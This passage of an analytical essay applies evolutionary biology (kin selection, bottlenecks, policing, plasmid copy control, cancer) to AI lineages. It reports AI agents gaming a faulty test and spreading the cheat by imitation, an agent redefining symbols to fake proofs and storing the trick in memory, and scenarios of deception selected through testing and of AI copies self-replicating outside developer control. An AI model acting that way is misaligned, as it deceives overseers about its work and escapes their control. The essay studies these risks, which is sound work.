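Boudry condensed these objections into a commentary in *PNAS*, the journal that had published the original paper. In July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in *Reply to Boudry* that even careful breeding can go wrong, because developers have to judge a complex system by its behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always worked this way, and that they selected dogs for thousands of years without knowing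 any genetics.

A dog breeder's mistake affects one litter, but an AI developer's mistake can affect customers everywhere at once, because they may all be using the same model. A model that fails badly once in a million tasks has a 99% chance of getting through 10,000 tests without such a failure. If customers then give it 100 million tasks a day, it will fail badly about 100 times a day.

The reply also argues that deception, whether evolved or trained, gives AI systems leverage over people, which a system could use to gain the ability to replicate. Boudry denies that current models deceive in the biological sense. A moth whose markings fool predators leaves more offspring, but a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone.

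This overlooks the tests that a model must pass before release. If a model hides a harmful tendency during testing, its developer may release it and build the next version from it, which may inherit the tendency. Boudry notes elsewhere that companies retrain models that behave deceptively, but they can do so only when they notice the deception. Developers who remove only the deception they detect may, over several versions, select for deception that is harder to detect. Boudry and Friederich accept that this could happen in principle but know of no convincing reason to expect it.

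Müller and colleagues say that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions. They say this could lead to an ecosystem even though the ability did not evolve, and they think governments should prepare for the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. Boudry answers that such precaution ignores the benefits of a technology, and cites opposition to nuclear power, which led to more deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. Yet Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the dispute is mainly about how close current systems are to going feral and how bad it would be if they did.

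Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable. They want to know whether a model and the software around it together form an evolutionary loop, and list five properties to check:

- It can replicate or start new instances on its own.
- Prompts, memories, code or other features persist and pass to later versions.
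- It has ways to vary, such as rewriting its code or merging with other models.
- Something selects among the variants, such as benchmark scores, sales or success at avoiding deletion.
- It can act on its surroundings, for example through a web browser or rented computers.

Many current agents have several of these properties. An assistant that edits its own notes and uses a browser has at least three, and its developer selects among versions of it. It usually lacks the first property, because people or their software control when another instance starts.

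Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, merged models and other inherited parts. Their proposed limits include bans on AI systems that acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. These rules are clear, but Rana and Singh do not say how much variation or inheritance would be too much. They want regulators to ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" Ordinary model releases already form lineages in the sense of shared descent, so the question is really whether a lineage could continue without people choosing its next members.

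### When replication becomes the test

The difference between selecting for usefulness and selecting for replication is clearest in simple programs. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compares two methods. In an evolutionary algorithm, the researcher's software scores each candidate, picks the best and makes the next generation from them. Self-replicating programs copy themselves and don't need to be scored. They must meet certain conditions to survive, and those that survive longer tend to make more copies.

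For AI lineages to move from the first arrangement to the second, systems would have to start new copies and obtain computing power without anyone's approval. The copies would also have to inherit whatever made their parents good at spreading, but vary enough for some to spread better than others. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers cannot evolve into humans' successors unless they learn to replicate completely without human help and keep getting better at it. Finally, people would have to lose the power to decide which lineages continue, because spreading fast is a disadvantage as long as a developer can delete a fast-spreading variant and all its descendants.

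Domestication would not rule out such a change. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of animals and plants that have gone feral, stresses that domestication is not always a one-way process, but that it can leave organisms less able to thrive in nature. The first feral AI systems might likewise be poor at surviving, because people would have selected their ancestors for traits other than survival.

Selection can also act on usefulness and replication at the same time. Richards (2026), in *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, began with random 32-byte programs that had no instructions for copying themselves. The programs mutated and interacted in pairs, and those that correctly evaluated a polynomial got more chances to interact. Self-replication and problem-solving evolved together, and the pressure to solve problems made compact, robust replicators appear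 sooner. When the experiment penalized computation, programs were more likely to evolve to stop early during the test but run in full when copying themselves.

An AI system that sold its services and spent the income on running more copies of itself would be in a similar position. Customers would still choose it for being useful, but the number of its descendants would also depend on how much of its income it spent on copying.

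## Making the parts alike

Selection can act among the parts of a collective only if they have heritable differences. If every cell in a body carries the same genes, no cell line can outcompete another because of its genes, and the within-collective term of the Price equation is zero. The simplest way for a collective to get uniform parts is to grow from a single founder.

### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection favours altruism, which in this theory means giving up some of one's own lifetime offspring to help another individual reproduce. For a young animal that could either leave and breed or stay and help its parents, Bourke writes Hamilton's rule as:

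b × r(siblings) > c × r(offspring)

Here b is the number of extra siblings the helper raises, c is the number of its own offspring it gives up, and r is its relatedness to each. Relatedness is 0 between random members of a population, 1/2 between parent and offspring in sexual species, and 1 between clones.

A cell that stays attached to its parent cell has a relatedness of 1 both to its sister cells and to any daughters it might produce alone. The two values of r cancel, so selection favours helping whenever b is greater than c. The same is true for an animal whose parents mate only with each other, because its relatedness to both siblings and offspring is 1/2. If the mother instead mates with two males who father equal numbers of young, average relatedness to siblings falls to 3/8, and a helper must raise four siblings for every three offspring it gives up to break even. With very many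 fathers, it must raise two siblings for every offspring it gives up.

Clones and monogamous families therefore have the same threshold for helping, but Bourke points out that cells in a clone have no conflict over reproduction, while daughters in a monogamous family can still be in conflict over which of them replaces their mother. The daughter who takes over raises her own young, while her sisters raise nieces and nephews, who are less closely related to them than their own young would be.

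Hamilton's rule describes what selection favours over many generations, so it does not predict that any two identical things will help each other. Copies of an AI model have a relatedness of 1 in their weights, but their behaviour towards one another comes from training, which may never have rewarded them for helping other copies.

### Why the number of founders matters

A bottleneck is a stage at which a collective restarts from one or a few parts. The number of parts affects how much of the variation lies between collectives rather than within them. Suppose that n unrelated asexual founders start each collective and contribute equally to it, and that offspring are exactly like their parents. Each collective's average for a trait is then the mean of n independent values, so if the trait has variance V among the founders, the averages have variance V/n. Therefore 1/n of the variation lies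 between collectives, which is all of it with one founder and a tenth with ten.

The cooperators and hoarders of the earlier example show how much difference this makes. Suppose that half of all founders are cooperators and that chance decides which founders end up together:

| Founders per group | Variation between groups | Cooperator share after one generation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 50% → 85.7% |
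| 2 | 50% | 50% → 64.3% |
| 6 | 17% | 50% → 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 50% → 47.1% |

Members of an all-cooperator group leave 2.5 more offspring each than members of an all-hoarder group, but a cooperator leaves 0.5 fewer than a hoarder in the same group. With n founders per group, the two effects balance when 2.5/n = 0.5 × (1 − 1/n), which gives n = 6. Cooperators become more common when groups have fewer than six founders and less common when they have more.

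One bottleneck isn't enough to keep cells alike, because mutation keeps producing new differences. *Does High Relatedness Promote Cheater‐Free Multicellularity in Synthetic Lifecycles?* notes that cheating mutants can arise even among genetically identical cells and cause cooperation to break down. Repeated bottlenecks expose these mutants to selection between bodies. A cell that stops cooperating may do well inside its own body, but as *Multicellularity in animals* (2022) explains, a body that grows from such a cell contains only uncooperative cells and competes badly with others. Uncooperative cell lines therefore rarely outlast the body in which they arose.

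A bottleneck also makes the traits of a collective heritable. *Spontaneous Emergence of Multicellular Heritability* (2023) found that clonal groups have substantial heritability as soon as they form, although many biologists had assumed that new multicellular groups must evolve further first. It also found that a group trait is nearly always more heritable than the underlying cell trait. Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Connectionism*, give the example of a giraffe. Each giraffe grows from one cell, so its cells do not compete for representation in its offspring, but giraffes can still inherit differences in fitness and compete with one another.

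### Clonal groups and multicellular life

If uniform parts matter this much, multicellular species whose bodies grow from one cell should have gone further toward individuality than species whose bodies form when separate cells come together. Fisher, Cornwallis and West (2013), in *Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity*, tested this on 168 species from nearly all the multicellular branches of life. In 149 species, groups form when daughter cells stay with their parent, which makes the group clonal. In the other 19, free-living cells that may be unrelated gather into a group. They accounted for ancestry in the comparison, since closely related species often share traits because they inherited them.

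Fisher and colleagues counted a transition as complete if a species must be multicellular to finish its life cycle. Nine of the 12 lineages with clonal groups had reached that point, but none of the five with gathering cells had. If the way groups form made no difference, all nine would fall among the clonal lineages by chance only about 1% of the time. Nothing obvious prevents gathering cells from becoming dependent on the group, since they would just have to gather in every generation and not only in hard times. Fisher and colleagues conclude that genetic conflict keeps them from doing so.

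Clonal species also had about six times as many cell types and were about twice as likely to have sterile cells, which help the body but leave no offspring. They had roughly 100 times as many cells, but this difference was not statistically significant, because cell numbers vary enormously and multicellularity has evolved only a few times.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Fisher and colleagues inferred relatedness from how groups form rather than measuring it in each species. In the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum*, whose cells gather to form groups, average relatedness within natural groups is 0.98, so either a small departure from clonality matters a great deal or something else about growing from one cell matters too. Starting from one cell could, for example, make it easier for cells to coordinate their development. Fisher and colleagues accept this possibility but argue that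 it explains only how different cell types become possible, not why selection favours them. Clonality also does not guarantee the transition, since three clonal lineages never completed it.

### One queen and one mate

Ants, bees and wasps reproduce sexually, so the members of a colony cannot be clones, as the cells of most bodies are. The closest equivalent is a colony founded by one queen who has mated with one male. Many living species don't meet this condition. Honeybee queens, for example, mate with many males. The entomologist E. O. Wilson argued from such cases that close kinship was a result of colony life rather than a cause of it.

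Hughes and colleagues (2008) tested Wilson's view in *Ancestral Monogamy Shows Kin Selection Is Key to the Evolution of Eusociality*. They collected data on how often females mate in 267 species of ants, bees and wasps with worker castes or helpers. The data covered eight of the nine times such colonies evolved in these insects. The researchers placed the species on a family tree and calculated the most likely mating habits of their ancestors. In all eight lineages, the ancestral females mated with a single male, and mating with several males always came later.

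Females mated with more than two males only in species whose workers had lost the ability to mate and take over as queen. This count weights males by their share of the offspring. The pattern helps to explain how one honeybee colony can have so many fathers. Close kinship seems to have been important while daughters could still leave and breed. Once they no longer could, relatedness fell in some lineages, but the colonies still held together, partly through policing.

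In Scientific American's *Monogamy and the Queen Bee*, Wilson objected that the study lacked data on many lineages that never evolved such colonies, and that multiple mating has explanations unrelated to kinship. The first objection is a good one, because if many solitary insects also mate only once, monogamy cannot be what distinguishes the lineages that became social. But it does not explain why all eight social lineages began with monogamy, and that pattern is hard to reconcile with Wilson's claim that relatedness came afterwards. Monogamy therefore looks necessary for such colonies to evolve, though many species may be monogamous without ever evolving them.

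### Castes as a point of no return

Jacobus Boomsma and Richard Gawne argue in *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return* (2018) that an evolutionary transition counts as major only if it is irreversible. For insect colonies, they think the decisive step comes when workers can no longer leave because they belong to permanent castes and never mate, as in the stricter test for superorganisms. A helper that can still mate may leave if conditions improve, so its altruism depends on circumstances. By this standard the superorganisms are the ants, the vespine wasps (such as hornets and yellowjackets), the higher termites, and the honeybees and their close relatives.

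In this account, permanent castes require strict monogamy and complex bodies require growth from a single cell, but neither condition is sufficient. For castes, helping must also bring a net genetic benefit. If siblings and offspring are equally related to the helper, b must stay above c for many generations before selection can make the helper's role a fixed part of its development. Boomsma and Gawne also argue that these transitions did not need a reduction in conflict to begin, because monogamy had already made siblings as valuable as offspring. In their view, any later conflict affected only how colonies were refined.

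Bourke agrees about the origin of multicellular bodies but not about insect colonies, where daughters could from the start be in conflict over replacing the queen. Bourke also finds it unclear how permanent castes evolved. Zhuang and colleagues induced bumblebee workers to mate and found colonies, which raises another difficulty because bumblebees belong to one of the groups that Boomsma and Gawne consider past the point of no return. But a few workers founding small colonies in an experiment does not show that a whole species could go back to solitary life. Boomsma and Gawne accept that some lineages lose parts of their social organisation, usually because they become parasites, and claim only that none returns to its ancestral free-living state.

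Whether a lineage can return to a simpler form may depend on how it became complex. *Adaptive evolutionary trajectories in complexity* (2025) modelled single-celled organisms that could evolve to form groups and specialise under stress. Mutations that made groups easier to form helped preserve them, while mutations that improved growth or survival pushed lineages back towards single-celled life. The order of mutations also mattered, because some early ones locked populations into complex forms.

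### Copies of one saved model

Restarting AI copies from one saved model is a bottleneck with a single founder, at least for the weights, and it is stricter than any in biology. The cells of a large animal collect mutations as they divide, but the copies' weights stay the same however many of them run, unless someone trains them further. A developer can check that two files of weights match bit for bit.

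Copies of an AI model with identical weights may still differ in their memories and instructions. Suppose a company starts 100 copies from one file, lets each keep its own notes for a month, and then uses those notes to start the next 100. The new copies inherit notes from 100 sources, although their weights all come from one file. If a copy's notes affect how many successors it gets, selection can act among the copies even though their weights are identical. To remove all heritable differences, the company would have to restart every copy from the same weights, instructions and memory, much as the researcher Carl Shulman proposed in 2010 for groups of brain emulations.

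A copy's context (the text it is currently working with) matters less if it disappears when the task ends. Two copies might behave very differently because one has just read a misleading document, but that difference, like a scar, is not heritable. It becomes heritable if the copy writes the misleading claim into a file that its successors read.

### How identical agents learn to cheat

Even agents that start out identical can diverge quickly, and one bad example can then change the behavior of most of a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the test and told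 agents to report any task they could not complete.

Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, with fixed weights. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that could read one another's earlier submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In later experiments, many agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected.

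Vaid tested how far cheating would spread from one agent in 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. The planted agent cheated in every round. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat was planted to 30% three rounds later. Warnings from honest agents kept the share at 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

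Cheating spread in these networks because the agents read one another's work, not because of selection among them. Every position in a network held one agent in each round, whatever that agent had submitted before, so cheaters left no more successors than honest agents did. In the Price equation, this kind of change falls under the third term, which covers changes in traits during transmission, and both covariance terms can be zero while it happens.

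The two processes need different remedies. Identical weights prevent selection among copies on differences in their weights, but they don't stop imitation and may make it worse, since all the copies share the same weaknesses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, while nearly all agents running gpt-5.6-luna copied the cheat. A team of copies of one model could therefore be very robust or very fragile, depending on the model.

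Restarting the agents did help. When agents who had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem in the same conversation, with no teammates' work to read, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents who had never seen one. Vaid then gave the new problem to fresh agents who received only written notes from their predecessors. Of these, 39% cheated if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if not, a gap that could be due to chance. The restart worked as a bottleneck because most of the bad influence in the conversation did not pass into the notes.

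Notes will not always filter out a cheat so well. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes AI agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent discovered that it could make an unproven claim trivially true by redefining a theorem's symbols, and it recorded the trick in its memory as a breakthrough to keep for future runs. The platform also saved every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent proofs while looking for good techniques.

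A memory like that could turn imitation into selection if a developer started more agents from the memories of those with the highest scores. Cheats that passed the checks would then gain descendants, so cheating would covary with reproduction. Even without this, the tricks themselves might be under selection, since Lewontin's conditions apply to cultural inheritance too and a trick that more agents copy becomes more common. But the competing units would then be tricks, which could spread without any AI copy outreproducing another.

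### A clone that destroys its hosts

Identical parts have no genetic conflict with one another, but they can still exploit outsiders. A clear example is the Cape honeybee of South Africa. In most honeybees, workers cannot mate and any eggs they lay develop into males, but Cape workers can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into females. One worker can therefore found a line of near-identical daughters.

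In 1990, beekeepers moved about 400 Cape honeybee colonies north into the range of another subspecies, the African honeybee *Apis mellifera scutellata*. Cape workers entered the African colonies and began to lay eggs. In Live Science's *Single bee is making an immortal clone army*, the biologist Benjamin Oldroyd says that all of today's parasitic workers descend from one worker alive that year, and that they destroy about 10% of the host subspecies' colonies each year.

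Martin, Wossler and Kryger (2002), in *Usurpation of African Apis mellifera scutellata colonies*, examined 120 infested colonies, 55 of them already dead and empty. In nine of the ten colonies where they studied foraging, the clones averaged 22% of the adult bees but only 2.7% of the foragers, so the hosts gathered nearly all the food. As the hosts died off, food ran short and larvae starved, while the clones kept laying, sometimes 50 eggs to a cell. A simulation based on these data predicted that an infested colony would collapse within 56 to 105 days. The remaining clones then die or leave, and some reach other hives, often because beekeepers transport infested colonies.

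Hamilton's rule helps explain the result. The clones' relatedness to each other is close to 1, but their relatedness to the host queen's offspring is close to 0, so kin selection does not favor sparing the host's brood. Restraint might still benefit the clones, because a longer-lived host colony could raise more of them, but they are so alike that selection has very little variation to act on. The uniformity that prevents conflict among the clones also leaves few heritable differences between infested colonies.

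Mixing can cause trouble even when every individual reproduces asexually. In the Japanese ant *Pristomyrmex punctatus*, all females normally both work and lay eggs. *Cancer: an emergent property of disturbed resource-rich environments?* describes a cheater lineage in this species whose members lay more eggs and do little work. A colony avoids this danger only if outsiders stay out. According to Bourke's summary of Boomsma's later work, major transitions require such closure, meaning that no new genes enter a group after it is founded.

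Copies of an AI model often deal with agents outside their group. A company may run agents built on several models in one system, or let its agents deal with other companies' agents. In such a setting, a thousand copies of one model could cooperate perfectly with each other while using up shared computing power or passing off bad work on other agents. We therefore can't infer from a lineage's uniformity how it will treat people or other AI systems.

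### Copies that can still leave

A skin cell cannot live for long outside the body, and a worker ant cannot found a normal colony without a queen. AI copies usually don't depend on one another in this way, so a developer can take one copy from a team of 1,000 and use it to start another team within hours.

Developers could make copies more dependent on each other, for example by training one to plan and another to write code until neither could manage a whole project. The change would be easy to reverse as long as someone kept the older, more general weights. An ant lineage whose workers have lost the ability to mate has no stored copy of its solitary ancestor to return to. Progress in AI may also work against integration, because each new model that can handle a whole project alone removes a reason to keep a team of specialists together. Similarly, better growth or survival favoured a return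 to single cells in the 2025 model.

This reversibility helps people keep control, because they can break up a group of copies that behaves badly and still have working systems. It also leaves a danger that bodies and most insect colonies have largely eliminated, which is that a member could start its own lineage outside the group. Most honeybee workers that enter another colony can leave only sons, so they cannot start a self-perpetuating line of workers. The Cape worker of 1990 could produce daughters like herself, and an AI copy that gained access to its own weights and enough computing power could likewise reproduce itself outside its group.

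## Controlling which parts reproduce

A collective can also let its parts vary but prevent the variation from affecting which parts have descendants in the next generation of collectives. A mutant skin cell may divide faster than its neighbours, but none of its daughters will become an egg or a sperm. The within-collective term of the Price equation is then zero over a whole generation of bodies.

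### Germ cells and body cells

Early in development, many animals set aside their germ cells, which give rise to eggs and sperm. The remaining cells form the body and leave no descendants beyond it. *Volvox carteri*, one of the volvocine algae, has a simple version of this arrangement. According to *The Genetics of Fitness Reorganization during the Transition to Multicellularity* (Grochau-Wright, Nedelcu and Michod, 2023), an asexual individual has 1,000 to 2,000 small cells that swim and at most 16 large ones that reproduce.

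Whether a cell becomes a body cell or a germ cell depends on its size. The embryo divides evenly until it has 32 cells, and then the 16 at the front divide unevenly, each producing one large daughter and one small one. Once division ends, cells narrower than 8 thousandths of a millimetre become body cells. The gene *regA* switches on in them and stops them from developing into germ cells, and they never divide again. In mutants without working *regA*, the body cells develop normally at first but then turn into reproductive cells. Cells of this alga swim poorly while they divide, so a colony needs most of its cells not to reproduce. Grochau-Wright and colleagues think that *regA* evolved from a gene that single-celled ancestors used to postpone reproduction under stress.

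A separate germ line doesn't stop selection among body cells, as the *NOTCH1* mutants in the human gullet show, but the successful cells die with the body. Germ cells can still compete with one another. Some mutations that cause inherited disorders, such as Apert syndrome, also make sperm-producing cells multiply, so older fathers are more likely to pass them on. Plants have a weaker barrier, because a branch that grows from a mutant cell can produce flowers.

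### Fair meiosis and one-parent inheritance

Genes can compete inside an organism too. Bourke points out that multicellular bodies could begin without conflict among their cells only because earlier transitions had already controlled conflicts among genes.

One of these controls is fair meiosis. Meiosis is the kind of cell division that makes eggs and sperm, and it normally gives each of an animal's two versions of a gene a 50% chance of reaching any one offspring. A gene can then leave more copies only by increasing the number of young the animal leaves. Meiotic drive genes get into more than half of the offspring. A male house mouse with one copy of a stretch of DNA called the *t* haplotype can pass it to more than 90% of his young, although males with two copies are sterile. While rare, a gene that reached 90% of its carriers' offspring could spread even if carriers had 40% fewer young,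 because it would reach 54 of 60 offspring, compared with 50 of 100 under fair meiosis. Having fewer young also reduces the number of copies left by genes elsewhere in the genome, which don't benefit from the drive, so selection favours any that suppress it.

Mitochondria, which were once independent organisms, pose a similar problem. If both parents passed them on, two lineages would meet in every fertilised egg, and the one that copied itself faster could take over even if it produced less energy. In most animals and plants, only one parent, usually the mother, passes on mitochondria, so those within each offspring vary little and selection among them is weak.

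This solution has created a conflict of its own. Mitochondria in pollen are not passed on to offspring, and many flowering plants have evolved mitochondrial genes that stop the plant from making pollen, which can leave more resources for seeds. Nuclear genes that restore pollen production have evolved in response. Bourke notes that any major transition can introduce a new conflict that needs its own control.

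### Worker policing

In policing, some members of a collective stop others from reproducing in ways that harm the collective. The best-studied cases are in worker bees, ants and wasps. Workers that cannot mate can still lay eggs that develop into males, but other workers or the queen often eat these eggs.

Kinship explains part of this behaviour. If a honeybee queen mates with ten males, a worker's relatedness is 0.5 to her own sons, 0.25 to the queen's sons and about 0.15 to other workers' sons. Each worker therefore gains by laying eggs herself and by removing other workers' eggs. If the queen mates with only one male, relatedness to other workers' sons rises to 0.375, and kinship alone would no longer favour policing. Workers in some such species police anyway. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* argues that biologists had neglected another reason for policing, which is that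 egg-laying by workers reduces the colony's labour.

To find out whether policing keeps workers from reproducing, Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared nine wasp species and the honeybee. They measured policing by how much worse worker-laid eggs survived than queen-laid eggs, so at 98% effectiveness a worker's egg has a fiftieth of the queen's egg's chance. They dissected workers to see how many had active ovaries. Six of the ten species show the range:

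| Species | Relatedness among workers | Policing effectiveness | Reproductive workers, queen present | Reproductive workers, queen absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paper wasp *Polistes chinensis* | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32% | 26% |
| Red wasp | 0.58 | 72.3% | 9.2% | 20% |
| Saxon wasp | 0.62 | 87.5% | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
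| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1% | 29.7% |

Across all ten species, the correlation between effective policing and worker reproduction was −0.94, and the result held after correcting for shared ancestry. Ten species is a small sample, and the paper wasp is an outlier, but the pattern holds without it. Among the other nine species, fewer than 3% of workers were reproductive in the four where policing was at least 98% effective, compared with 5.7% to 11.9% in the remaining five.

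In colonies with a queen, more workers reproduced in species whose workers were more closely related, the opposite of what one might expect. In queenless colonies, where policing stops, fewer workers reproduced in species with more closely related workers, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Wenseleers and Ratnieks conclude that high relatedness was probably necessary for worker behaviour to evolve, but that policing is now the main check on selfish reproduction.

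Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculate how many workers would lay eggs if nobody stopped them. Suppose that e workers lay and w workers work. A worker that switches to laying replaces some of the colony's males with her own sons, a gain that shrinks as e rises, and she reduces the colony's output by a share of 1/w. In a large colony where workers produce most of the males, the two effects balance when the share of layers is:

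e / (e + w) = (1 − R) / (1 + R)

Here R is the relatedness among workers. The formula gives 14% for a queen with one mate (R = 0.75), 33% for two mates and 54% for ten. In queenless honeybee colonies the share is 36%, fairly close to the figure for ten mates, but when a queen is present it is about 500 times lower. Kinship alone therefore cannot explain why honeybee workers reproduce so little.

Most workers in a policed colony don't try to lay eggs, which *When Resistance Is Useless* (2004) calls acquiescence. If nestmates will almost certainly eat a worker's eggs, she gains little by laying them, so selection favours workers that put the effort into the colony instead.

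Honeybee workers also control which larvae become queens. Ratnieks and Wenseleers estimate that about half of female larvae would become queens if they could choose, but only about one in 10,000 does, because workers feed the rest too little. *Melipona* bees rear queens and workers in identical sealed cells, so workers cannot control a larva by limiting its food. Up to 20% of *Melipona* females become queens, and the workers kill nearly all of these queens.

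Where policing is strong, selection for ways around it is also strong. Parasitic Cape honeybee workers lay eggs that their hosts fail to remove, possibly because the eggs smell like a queen's. Workers of two Asian honeybee species lay eggs in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing. Some bumblebee workers kill their mother.

### Copy limits inside bacteria

The closest biological precedent for a copy cap is the control of plasmids, small pieces of DNA, usually circular, that copy themselves inside bacteria separately from the chromosome. *A mathematician's guide to plasmids* explains that too many copies slow the cell's growth, while too few leave some daughter cells with none. If a dividing cell distributes its plasmids at random, one daughter receives none in one in eight divisions when there are four copies, but in only about one in 500,000 when there are 20.

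*The Evolution of Collective Restraint* (Kentzoglanakis, García López and colleagues, 2013) describes how the plasmid R1 keeps its number of copies steady. Every copy produces an inhibitor at a constant rate, and the inhibitor breaks down quickly, so its concentration reflects how many copies are present. The inhibitor blocks the step that starts replication, so all the copies replicate more slowly when there are many of them and faster when there are few.

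Three heritable traits of the plasmid affect this system: its basic replication rate, how much inhibitor it makes, and how strongly its own starting mechanism binds the inhibitor. Kentzoglanakis and colleagues call the second trait policing and the third obedience. A mutant that binds the inhibitor weakly replicates faster than its neighbours and tends to take over the cell. A mutant that makes less inhibitor gains no advantage, because it speeds up every plasmid in the cell equally. The biologist Johan Paulsson had recognised this difference in 2002, suggesting that selection inside cells favours changes that speed up only a plasmid's own replication, while selection among cells favours shared inhibitors.

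In the model of Kentzoglanakis and colleagues, plasmids that simply replicated slowly, without a shared inhibitor, had a stable number of copies only within a very narrow range of replication rates. Cells grew best right at the edge of that range, so selection among cells would push plasmids towards the point where replication ran out of control. When there was a shared inhibitor and plasmids responded to it, the best rate for the cell was well inside the stable range.

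Such restraint can last under three conditions. Plasmids must rarely move between cells, each new cell must come from few parent cells, and cells must far outnumber the plasmids in each cell. Plasmids that cannot transfer themselves to other cells meet the first condition, and bacteria that divide in two meet the other two easily.

*Sociobiological Control of Plasmid Copy Number in Bacteria* (Watve, Dahanukar and Watve, 2010) reports simulations in which mutants with slightly more copies displaced the original plasmid and were then displaced by mutants with even more. But each increase brought a smaller advantage inside the cell and a larger disadvantage for the cell, until the original low-copy plasmid could return. Plasmids with different copy numbers could therefore coexist with no single winner, as in a game of rock, paper, scissors.

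Experiments have found both kinds of selection. In *A High-Resolution View of Adaptive Event Dynamics in a Plasmid*, researchers grew *E. coli* with a plasmid for antibiotic resistance. Mutations in the plasmid's replication control appeared early and may have helped the cell at first by giving it more resistance genes. But these mutations never reached 1% and were declining by the end.

Rossine, Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *Intracellular competition shapes plasmid population dynamics*, directly measured competition between plasmids inside cells. They joined two plasmids into one ring, so that every cell carried equal numbers of both, and then used an enzyme to split them apart. They held single cells in place in a device so that differences in cell growth would not affect the result. The share of cells carrying both plasmids halved about every 22 cell divisions. Plasmids with less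 active genes tended to win, so a plasmid that gave the cell less antibiotic resistance could displace one that gave it more. Even two plasmids that differed in little more than the colour of a fluorescent marker did not compete equally.

Limiting the number of copies therefore doesn't determine which copies make up that number. If a cell always holds 20 plasmids, a mutant can still spread from one of them to all 20. Similarly, capping the size of each AI lineage doesn't stop competition within it.

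### Limits on cell division, and how cancers escape them

Animal cells have a different limit, which applies to the number of generations rather than the number of cells. Telomeres, the stretches of repeated DNA at the ends of chromosomes, shorten when a cell divides because the copying machinery cannot finish the very end of the molecule, and most human cells stop dividing after about 50 divisions. This limit is loose, since 50 doublings of one cell would produce around a million billion cells, more than 30 times as many as a human body contains. It still matters for tumours because many of their cells die as they grow, so reaching a given size takes far more divisions than the size suggests.

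The enzyme telomerase rebuilds telomeres. Germ-line cells need it to keep dividing from one generation to the next, but most human body cells switch it off, which limits how many times they can divide. This limit fails in cancer because every body cell still carries the means to remove it. Around 85% to 90% of human cancers switch the telomerase gene back on, and most of the others lengthen their telomeres in another way.

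Bodies' other defences against cancer either work inside the cell, for example by halting division when something goes wrong, or depend on signals from surrounding tissue that keep a cell in its place. *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* (Bertolaso and Dieli, 2017) calls these defences extremely effective, because people get cancer less than once in a lifetime on average despite having trillions of cells that could start one.

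They also doubt that mutation and selection fully explain cancer. A mutation that would be dangerous in one tissue may do nothing in another, and some invasive cells use the same programmes that move cells around in embryos. If the surrounding tissue helps determine whether a cell turns malignant, checking the cell's genes would not be enough.

Nearly all cancers die with the body in which they arose, but a few spread to other animals. A tumour that dogs pass on when they mate began in one dog several thousand years ago, and its cells have kept reproducing for thousands of generations since that dog died. Tasmanian devils spread two separate facial tumours by biting one another, and leukaemia-like cancers pass between clams and other shellfish, probably through seawater. These cancers are now separate parasitic lineages, like the Cape honeybee clone.

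Such cases are rare partly because the immune system usually destroys cells from another individual. Other bodies therefore back up a body's controls on its own cells by rejecting any that get out. The equivalent for AI would be data centres that block copies they cannot identify, which would matter most after a developer's own controls failed.

### Whether larger collectives need stronger control

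People have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, but they don't have vastly more cancer. The epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out this mismatch in the 1970s, and it became known as Peto's paradox. It is surprising because if a single cancerous cell can kill the whole body, a body with more cells should be in more danger. If a small animal had a 1% lifetime risk of cancer, an animal with 1,000 times as many cells, each with the same risk, would almost certainly get cancer and would have ten tumours on average.

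Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, rejected the paradox after analysing post-mortem records from 263 species of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. Earlier studies had mostly compared the proportion of animals with tumours. Butler and colleagues instead modelled the number of tumours, allowing for how many animals had been examined, and found that larger species had more cancer in all four groups. Birds and mammals whose ancestors had changed size quickly had less cancer than expected for their size. For the Asian elephant, this rapid change in size was associated with a 56% lower predicted rate, about what they would expect for an animal the size of a tiger.

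Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, replied that Peto had never said there was no association between body size and cancer. The puzzle is that cancer rises so little with size, and their own earlier work had also found a modest increase. They also objected that the measure of evolutionary speed is equally high for a lineage that shrank quickly and one that grew quickly. Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, likewise argued that a small increase in cancer cannot refute the paradox, which is about the absence of an enormous increase.

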